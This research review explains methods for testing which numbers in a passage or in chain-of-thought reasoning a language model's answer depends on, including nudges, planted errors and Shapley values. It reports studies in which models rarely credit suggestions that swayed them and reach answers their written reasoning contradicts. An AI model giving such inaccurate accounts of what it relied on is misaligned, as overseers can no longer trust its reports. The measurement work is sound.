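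Difficulty is one likely cause. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The models were usually right when the quantities were far apart, but accuracy dropped sharply when they were close. If a question depends on a close comparison, nudging an irrelevant number leaves the comparison just as close, so the model's answer is equally unreliable in all ten runs.

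Suppose that fragile questions flip on 60 per cent of nudges to irrelevant numbers, while all other questions never flip. The table keeps the same average flip rates as before:

| Average chance of a flip | Share of questions that are fragile | False flags if all questions are alike | False flags with fragile questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 62% | 49% |

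When flips are rare, the calculation that assumes they are independent is far too optimistic. False flags are concentrated in fragile questions, where the test would mark nearly every irrelevant number. If almost every number in a passage is marked, the question may therefore be fragile and many of the marks may be false.

The ten comparisons also share one original answer, so a single unlucky run can affect them all. Suppose a model answers 85 nine times in ten and 87 otherwise. If the original run gives 87, about nine of the next ten answers will differ from it, whatever the tester nudges. The test would then almost certainly mark every irrelevant number.

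Reddy and colleagues faced a similar problem because they used the same sums in many scripts. Their statistical model gave each sum its own level of difficulty, so that repeated results on one sum didn't count as independent evidence.

### Scoring answers that vary from run to run

Repeating the original question solves the problem of an unlucky first answer. It also allows a score between 0 and 1 in place of a yes-or-no flip. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, used such a score for deleting parts of a prompt, and it works equally well for nudges. If c is the share of runs that give the original answer before the edit, and c′ is the share afterwards, the score is

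S = (c − c′) / c,

with anything below 0 counted as 0. If 85 appears in nine of ten runs before a nudge and two of ten afterwards, the score is (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.9 ≈ 0.78. Levy and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and required at least five usable answers. They dropped questions on which no answer appeared in at least 70 per cent of the original runs.

Scores based on ten runs are still quite noisy. Suppose the model gives the original answer with probability 0.8, that answer appears in eight of the ten original runs, and the edit has no effect. The score will still average about 0.06, because decreases count in full while increases count as zero, and it has a 12 per cent chance of being 0.25 or more.

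More runs reduce this noise, but they can't replace control edits, because a model can give the same answer to a text every time and still change it when "somewhat" is replaced with "fairly". In the MedPerturb cases, Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and in 14 of them the answers changed more than repeated sampling could explain. Only 2 of those 14 also showed a detectably larger change than a matched paraphrase produced. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole difference.

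### A protocol for testing one passage

The football question, where the answer is 43 + 42 = 85, shows how to combine these checks:

1. **Repeat the unedited input.** Run it ten times and take the most common answer as the original. If that answer appears in fewer than seven runs, single flips mean little on this question, so run every edit several times and compare counts.
2. **Run control edits.** Make at least two small edits for each number, such as writing 39 as "thirty-nine" and replacing one nearby word with a synonym. Check that the correct answer is still 85.
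3. **Nudge each number.** Use the ten usual values, with the same model, settings and instructions as for the control edits.
4. **Put the answers in a standard form.** Count 85, 85.0, "eighty-five" and "85 yards" as the same answer. Record refusals and answers that were cut off separately.
5. **Compare the flips.** Use the control edits to set the threshold. If 10 per cent of them flip the answer, requiring four flips in ten keeps the chance of a false flag near 1 per cent, assuming independence.

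For a passage with 20 numbers, this takes 10 original runs, 40 control runs and 200 nudged runs. Forty control runs give only a rough estimate of how often edits that should not matter change the answer. If the answer changes in four of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 24 per cent.

A number close to the threshold therefore needs its own controls. Suppose the tester tries ten nudges and ten control edits for that number, and one of the control edits flips the answer. If three of the nudges also flip it, the difference is weak evidence that the answer depends on the number, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 29 per cent of the time. If eight nudges flip it, chance would produce so large a gap 0.3 per cent of the time.

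The new answers are worth reading as well as counting. If nudging the 39 usually gives 85 and occasionally gives 87, and the answer doesn't depend on the size of the nudge, the model is probably just inconsistent.

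## Numbers in written reasoning, and the model's own account of what it used

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning. For the football question, a model might write that Prater's kick was 43 yards and Kasay's was 42, and then add them. The 42 now appears in both the passage and the reasoning, and the total may depend on either copy.

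Nudging a number in the passage can't separate its effect from that of its copy in the reasoning, because the model writes its reasoning afresh after every nudge and the copy normally changes too. To test the copy, the tester has to edit the reasoning. They stop the model once it has written the 42, change that to 43, leave the passage unchanged and let the model continue. They also delete any total the model has already written, since the model could otherwise repeat it.

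| Edit | Answer if the model adds the numbers in its reasoning | Answer if it goes back to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 42 becomes 43 in the passage, and the model reasons afresh | 86 | 86 |
| 42 becomes 43 in the reasoning only | 86 | 85 |

Nudging the number in the passage changes the correct answer from 85 to 86. Editing the copy of that number in the model's reasoning leaves the correct answer at 85, so a model that then answers 86 has followed a mistake. If it answers 85, it either corrected the mistake or never used the copy.

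### Planting an error halfway through a solution

A 2023 post on an online forum described an early version of this experiment. The author had OpenAI's GPT-4 solve GSM8K problems step by step and kept the solutions that ended in the right answer. In each one, the author replaced a randomly chosen number in the reasoning with a random number at most 3 away, discarded everything after it and had the model write the rest again.

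If GPT-4 had used every number as written, nearly all the new answers would have been wrong. It still got 68 per cent of them right, while the older GPT-3.5 got 33 per cent. GPT-4 might have been able to solve these problems without any written steps, so the author also looked at only the problems it got wrong when it had to answer immediately. GPT-4 recovered from the error in 65 per cent of those.

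Readers of the post offered two explanations. Many numbers in a solution are copied from the question, so a model can restore them with almost no calculation. A model might also treat the wrong number as a typo and continue with the one it expected.

A newer experiment includes a clear case of the second. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of GSM8K solutions, with one calculation's result changed. In one problem, Carmen has 40 − 7 = 33 dollars, but the altered solution had 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, went back to 33 and reached the correct total. In another, Mark has 42 + 14 = 56 buttons and gives half away. The altered solution put the total at 54, and GPT-4o mini halved that to get 27 instead of 28.

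| Per cent correct | Correct first steps | One wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |

Each figure comes from 100 problems, so GPT 5.2's loss amounts to seven problems. The planted errors were often large, and 89 dollars is easier to catch than 34 would be. The solutions also came from the dataset, so the models were continuing someone else's work. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) avoids this by having each model write the first 100 tokens of its own solution. A second model then alters them, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continues as if it had never stopped. This isn't possible with many commercial models because the company hides the reasoning.

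The difficulty of the problem seems to matter more than the size of the error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered a number or an operation in solutions that Gemma 2 9B had written itself. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K and 64.5 per cent on a set of harder sums with many steps. Within each set, the rate of wrong answers varied by at most 4 percentage points between adding one to a number, doubling it, and doubling it and adding three.

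Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both experiments. It followed about 12 per cent of Jia and Mu's errors on GSM8K, but its score fell 35 points on the same kind of problem in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's test. One likely reason is that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal always changed the result of a calculation. A model can restore a copied number from the question, but it has to redo the calculation to restore a result. A tester should therefore report edits to copied numbers and edits to results separately.

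When a model needs written steps to solve a problem, its answer depends heavily on them. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model to do long multiplication, which it could manage for larger numbers only by writing out the steps. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 while the model was working out 8493 × 7 = 59451, it wrote 59471, the result the altered digit implies. But changing a carried digit in 7967 × 1000 didn't change the result. The model seemed to copy the number when multiplying by 1, without using the carried digits it had written out.

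Large products are also hard to check. DeepSeek-R1 correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) then changed one digit of the 15-digit product in its reasoning and gave the reasoning back to it, and the model adopted the wrong product. Models caught the error more often when more digits were wrong, which doesn't fit well with Jia and Mu's finding that size hardly matters. But Cui and colleagues used very few problems, only six of them word problems.

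### When the reasoning stays wrong but the answer is right

A model can also recover from an error without correcting it in writing. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. In one example, whose numbers match the problem about Janet's ducks, the reasoning carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On GSM8K, 55 to 78 per cent of the solutions reached a wrong conclusion in the reasoning but then gave the correct answer. The models corrected the error in the reasoning less than 6 per cent of the time.

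This also happened on newly written problems, so memory doesn't explain it. It even happened when Phan and colleagues hid the question, so the models weren't just solving the problem again from the original text. But "3 + 4 = 6" still contains both operands, so a model can redo the sum without the question. Changing the 3 instead of the 6 would be a harder test.

When no errors were planted, a wrong conclusion in the reasoning was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9 per cent of cases. The planted error may therefore trigger a check that the model doesn't normally make. This is a reason for testers to record the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer separately.

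Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows why it is important to delete what follows the edit. Garcia gave models complete solutions and corrupted the last third of the steps, which lowered the accuracy of one small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the sentence stating the final answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been repeating the stated answer.

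Garcia also added a wrong final answer to otherwise correct reasoning. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for a model with 14 billion and 1 per cent for one with 32 billion. Garcia recommends asking the question without any reasoning as a control. If the model answers correctly without the reasoning, then a correct answer after the reasoning is edited is little evidence of whether the model uses it.

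### Shapley values: dividing credit between copies

Once the 42 is in both places, changing one copy may have no effect because the other is enough. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, deals with this by testing a number alongside every combination of the others. Let v(S) be a score for the model's output when only the numbers in the set S are visible, such as the probability of its original answer. With n numbers in all, the Shapley value of number i is

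φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of the set. This is the same as starting with every number hidden, revealing them one at a time in random order, and averaging how much the score rises when number i appears.

Suppose a passage states a number twice and either copy is enough for the answer. The score is 0 with both copies hidden and 1 otherwise. Hiding one copy leaves the score at 1, so each copy gets a removal score of 1 − 1 = 0. The Shapley value averages what a copy adds to the score over the two orders in which the copies can be revealed. The first copy revealed raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each copy comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

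The Shapley value alone doesn't show that the two numbers are copies, however. Two operands that are both necessary get the same value:

| | Score with only the first visible | Score with only the second visible | Score with both visible | Removal score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, either enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Two operands, both necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

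It is therefore worth calculating the removal scores too, which takes no extra runs.

The main drawback is the number of runs it takes. Ten numbers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and twenty have 1,048,576. A tester can estimate the values by sampling, but even 200 random orders of twenty numbers take about 3,800 runs.

The 2023 forum post used Shapley values to trace which earlier numbers in a solution each later number depended on. The author erased numbers, replacing them with underscores, rather than nudging them. Some results were expected, such as a 3 that depended heavily on the "23 − 20" just before it. In more capable models, each number's dependence was spread over more earlier numbers. The average entropy, a measure of this spread, was 0.80 for the oldest model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4, equivalent to an even split among 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 numbers.

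Those figures come from a single sample solution, and the author warned that the analysis was less rigorous than it should have been. The author also set negative Shapley values to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and called this somewhat unprincipled. Setting them to zero hides any number that made a later one less likely. One reader objected that Shapley values assume the numbers can arrive in any order, whereas order matters in a text. This isn't a fatal problem, because the formula only varies which numbers are visible and doesn't move them. But many of the combinations it uses leave the text full of blanks, unlike anything the model would normally read.

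### Asking the model which numbers it used

All these tests take many runs, while asking the model which numbers it used takes one. The question is whether its reply is accurate.

One way to test a model's account of what it used is to ask it to predict its own response to a change. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to revise GSM8K problems so that their own answer would become a given number. One problem starts with a box of jelly beans weighing 2 pounds. The weight triples, goes up by 2 and then doubles, giving (2 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 16. Asked to make the answer 25, Llama 3.1 70B changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem afresh, the model answered 26.

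Most of the models succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. They may still have had some idea which numbers mattered, because the starting weight is an operand. The task also requires working backwards from the answer, and here the starting weight had to be 3.5 pounds, which isn't a whole number.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used simpler predictions, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million given its floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They ran each of seven models on every combination of values, so they knew exactly which changes would flip its prediction. Then they asked the model to give one of those changes.

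The models usually proposed a change that worked but was far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to move a house above the threshold, it set all four numbers to their maximum in 46 per cent of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often proposed changes that were too small. On a similar task about people's incomes, the share of changes that flipped the prediction fell from 97 to 36 per cent. A model's own account is therefore a poor guide to how large a nudge should be.

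Larger models do better at this on text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the models were asked to name the key evidence before editing, their edits were closer to the words that people had marked as important but changed the classification less often, so a more convincing explanation can be less accurate.

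### Checking the model's account by removing information

In October 2026, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested the models' accounts directly. (This is a different group from the one that devised the ten-nudge rule.) They gave models trivia questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to end each reply with a line naming any information they had relied on. To check that line, they removed the suggestion and sampled four new answers. If c is the number of those four that match the suggestion, then the suggestion was

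- influential if the model's original answer matched it and c was 0 or 1
- not influential if the original answer didn't match it, or if c was 3 or 4
- left unscored if the original answer matched it and c was 2.

With four samples, a suggestion that had no effect can count as influential by chance. If a model gives the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, c will be 0 or 1 in 5 cases out of 16. In those cases, the suggestion will count as influential whenever the original answer happened to match it.

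Nine of the eleven leading models tested credited influential suggestions only 1 to 31 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent of them, but it also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that had no influence. Balanced accuracy accounts for both kinds of error by averaging the share of influential suggestions credited and the share of other suggestions not credited. A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.50.

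| | Influential suggestions credited | Other suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Suggestions rarely swayed these models, so the first column rests on between 126 and 282 cases per model.

Training can improve these accounts. Zhou, Sang and colleagues took open models' own replies, rewrote only the last line to match the results of the removal test, and trained the models on the edited replies. Balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86. On a larger set of questions, which included a type left out of training, it rose from 0.53 to 0.79.

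A simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores between 0.76 and 0.89, so the 0.86 is less impressive than it may seem. Cases where they match are harder, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. On these, the rule scores 0.50 by definition, while training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, which is better evidence that the model learned something about its own behaviour.

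When the researchers trained the same model to mention the suggestion's influence in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in the final answer. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of search results, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

The study removed whole suggestions and documents rather than single numbers, so its percentages may not apply to a question such as "which figures did you add?". Its test also measures dependence, not what the model relies on internally. The test counts a suggestion as not influential if it strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway, or if it pushes the model towards some third answer.

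*Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes versions of GPT-4o trained to give particular weights to the attributes of the options they chose between. When asked what weights they were using, they gave figures that correlated with the true ones at 0.54, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o without this training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe, among other things, how particular input tokens influence their output. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it.

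### Using nudges to check a list of numbers

Nudging a number is a better way to check a model's account of which numbers it used than removing the number, because removal can make the question unanswerable. Suppose nudging marks the 43 and the 42 in the football passage as numbers the answer depends on, but not the 39 or the 44, and the model's account lists the 43, the 42 and the 44. The account includes both marked numbers and correctly leaves out one of the other two, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75.

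An imperfect list can still save runs. If a passage has 20 numbers and the model names three, the tester can nudge those three separately, at ten runs each, and then nudge the other 17 together in ten more. If the answer changes no more often than it does after control edits, the model probably hasn't left out an operand, and the test has taken 40 runs instead of 200. If it changes more often, the tester can split the 17 into two groups and repeat the test on each. The nudges within a group should differ in size and direction, because raising two missing operands by one each would leave their difference unchanged.
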